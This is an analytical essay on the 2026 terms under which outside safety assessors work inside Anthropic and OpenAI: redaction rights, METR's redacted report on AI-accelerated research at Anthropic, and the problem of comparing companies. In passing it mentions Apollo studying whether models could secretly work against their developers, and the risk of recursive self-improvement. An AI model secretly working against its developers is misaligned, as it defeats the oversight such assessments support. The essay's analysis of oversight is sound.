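Since METR's pilot in early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. These assessors can see far more than anyone who tests a public chatbot, but only on terms the company accepts. In September both companies promised them editorial freedom, but in October Reuters reported that both had sought to restrict it. The terms that followed gave assessors less freedom than the companies had promised, but more than they had reportedly wanted to allow.

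### From the September pledges to the November contracts

Both companies started with a great deal of control over publication. Under the sample contract that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers needed written approval for anything they published, and the contract's terms were confidential. Anthropic had similar power over one METR text as late as 1 September 2026. METR (2026) explains that it drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off the final version.

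On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for outside evaluators inside the leading companies. Reuters quotes him as saying evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a matching pledge on access the same day, and OpenAI soon said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

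OpenAI limited that independence almost at once, in the principles for outside assessments it published on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time before publication to fix what assessors found, and could request redactions.

In private talks, the companies offered evaluators less freedom. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports from Reuters' two sources that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew determined their own methods and findings and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and sign off new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked.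 OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that assessors could say when the cuts were large.

A right to sign off a report is editorial control in any ordinary sense, so Anthropic's terms for new firms did not match Amodei's pledge. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and those terms may well have applied to Faculty too.

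METR got better terms from Anthropic, which announced on 15 October that METR would publish the results of its own risk assessments. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

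OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors a month later, on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and a research group called Transluce. Mowshowitz describes the planned work. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

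### What the terms allow

The table compares OpenAI's older sample contract with two of the newer arrangements.

| Clause | OpenAI's sample contract, 2025 | Anthropic and METR, 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can take out | Anything, since it must approve each publication | Any non-public information | On request, confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion |
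| Unfavourable findings | OpenAI could withhold approval | METR controls its own conclusions | OpenAI can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor can say about cuts | Only what OpenAI approves | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended heavily on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| What staff tell the assessor | Confidential unless OpenAI agrees | METR published some researchers' remarks | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

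Apollo's terms protect unfavourable findings most explicitly, but a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential. Suppose an assessor inside Elm learns that an unreleased model answers 38% of harmful requests. Elm could ask to remove the figure on the grounds that it describes an unreleased product, without mentioning that it is embarrassing. Under terms like Apollo's, the assessor could still conclude that the safeguards were weak and explain that Elm had removed the number. Readers would then know that Elm had a problem, but they couldn't compare its result with Dogwood's 11%.

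The right to disclose redactions is an improvement on METR's pilot, where the report noted only some of them. A company can't pass off a redaction as an absence of evidence if the assessor marks it. But readers can't tell from the mark whether the company removed a trade secret or a bad result, so the assessor has to state whether its conclusion would look weaker or stronger with the evidence restored.

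The clause on staff discussions could matter most for the evidence that justifies working inside a company. If an employee tells Apollo that a safety check was skipped, and no document confirms it, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. There is a fair reason for this, since employees can be mistaken and an informal remark is poor evidence. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but employees may be more guarded with an assessor that has done so.

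OpenAI's principles also give a company time to repair faults before publication. As with software flaws, this delay is likely to speed up repairs only if it ends on a known date.

### Why assessors need to see more than one company

Reuters reports that the companies feared embedded assessors might take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the assessors at work. Another was to bar assessors from working at two companies at the same time.

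The second proposal would protect secrets but make results harder to compare across companies. Suppose Alder's systems have five serious flaws and Elm's have ten. An assessor who finds 60% of flaws works at Alder, and a less skilled one who finds 30% works at Elm. Each reports three, so the companies look equally safe. If the first assessor had examined both, the totals would have been three and six. Readers can't correct for the difference between the assessors, especially if the companies have redacted the details of how each assessor worked.

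A ban on working with several developers at once would also make assessors more dependent on the company they assess. An assessor limited to one developer could lose all its inside access in a dispute over a redaction, whereas one working with four would still have access to the other three.

No such ban seems to cover METR as an organisation. OpenAI signed with METR a month after METR's team started at Anthropic, and METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A ban could still apply to individuals, with one team inside each company. METR (2026) says it already allows only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model, including which developer it belongs to. This lets one organisation work with several rivals, but it can leave nobody who knows enough about two of them to compare them.

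Two teams could get round this by following the same written procedure and having a third person, bound to secrecy by both companies, check that they graded the same way. An assessor could also move from one company to another after a waiting period, although a long wait would make the first company's results out of date.

Even without a ban, the assessments announced so far wouldn't support a ranking, because they cover different things. METR measured how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and will look for misbehaviour in a training run at OpenAI. OpenAI also expects several assessors to take different parts of its safety case according to their expertise. That may be the best way to find faults in one company, but a comparative evaluation has to use the same procedure for every company.

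Comparison is also harder when each developer has its own right to redact, because it requires the same figure from all of them. If each of five developers had a 30% chance of redacting a particular figure, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would leave it in would be only about 17%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first major test of the new publication terms came on 5 November 2026, when METR published its investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's AI research. If each model helps to build a better successor, capabilities could improve faster than Anthropic or anyone else can make them safe.

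Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR time with researchers and data that included internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it only partly tests that arrangement.

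Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't have surprised them. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

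The public could check only part of this. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a 1.9-fold increase, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who had only the benchmarks could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely accelerated. METR was more confident, partly because of evidence that readers couldn't see.

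METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said it had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

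METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a greater loss to readers. METR could have summarised a single clear measurement without losing much, but readers gain most from forming their own view, as Cotra wants them to, when the evidence is ambiguous.

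The gap was especially awkward where METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop research from speeding up further. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The public therefore learned METR's answer to perhaps the most important question in the assessment without most of the reasons for it.

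### Criticism that got through

METR criticised Anthropic despite the company's redaction right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

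METR could also compare Anthropic's public August report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

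That comparison required inside access. Its publication is good evidence that an assessor can report an unwelcome finding about a named company even when the company keeps a broad right to redact.

This test is less demanding than it looks, though. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. The finding also matched Amodei's own warnings. A report that Anthropic's safeguards were much worse than OpenAI's would have had neither benefit for the company, and might have led to a harder argument over redactions.

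### Trade secrets and the replies to them

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. The second reason concerns safety as well as money, since a company that wants the industry to slow down shouldn't publish details that would help others speed up.

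METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. The overlap was unusually large in this assessment because a competitor would also like to know why Anthropic's research had sped up. It would be much smaller in a test of safeguards, so a company would have a weaker case for redacting a figure like Elm's 38% on commercial grounds.

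Companies also disagree about which figures are too sensitive. Later in November OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time. It evidently thought it could publish at least some information about its training progress without serious harm.

Some critics of the redactions want the evidence shown to legislators rather than made public, which would avoid handing it to competitors. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should see the full report. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if Anthropic wouldn't have allowed the investigation without them. OpenAI's November terms met stronger opposition, and Mowshowitz reports that former safety researchers at the company found them unacceptable.

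METR can currently tell readers that a redaction mattered, but the company decides what is too sensitive to publish. A subpoena would leave the company in control of what the public can read. Redwood Research's proposal to have independent experts review redactions would address that control more directly.

### Whether control was the price of access

Mowshowitz sees the redactions as part of a bargain in which Anthropic showed METR more because it could control what METR published. This is probably right about the most sensitive evidence. It is hard to imagine Anthropic handing over internal training metrics and forecasts for future models if METR had been free to publish all of them.

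OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their control over what assessors published. OpenAI went from approving every publication in 2025 to requesting redactions from Apollo in 2026, while offering access to source code, training data and staff. Anthropic could edit METR's text in September but could not edit its conclusions in November. These comparisons are rough, because OpenAI's older contract covered tests before release and the September text appeared in Anthropic's own documentation for the model. Still, the changes are poorly explained by the idea that companies gave access in exchange for control, because they should then have demanded more control as they opened up further.

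Public commitments and rivalry fit that change better. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, and OpenAI's statement on editorial independence followed Amodei's within days. The two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters said the companies still wanted strict control about three weeks after Amodei's essay, so the promises apparently didn't settle the matter by themselves. But evaluators and journalists could hold the companies to them. Both companies had also made commitments under the White House accord, which OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil.

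The pledges can't explain everything, since Anthropic began sharing data with METR a month before Amodei's essay. Their existing relationship probably helped too. Anthropic says it gives more freedom to evaluators it has worked with before, and it had spent the past year working with METR on reviews of its risk reports. A new evaluator might have to accept a sign-off right for its first assessment and negotiate its removal later.

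Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to keep their secrets from competitors, but they accepted that assessors would publish conclusions about them by name. None of the demands Reuters reported was for a promise not to rank companies. The dispute therefore supports a limited right to redact technical details much better than it supports anonymity.

It also involved two companies that compete to look responsible. If Amodei promises to let evaluators in, Altman has a reason to make the same promise. Elm, which doesn't market itself on safety, could ignore both pledges and insist on approving everything evaluators publish.
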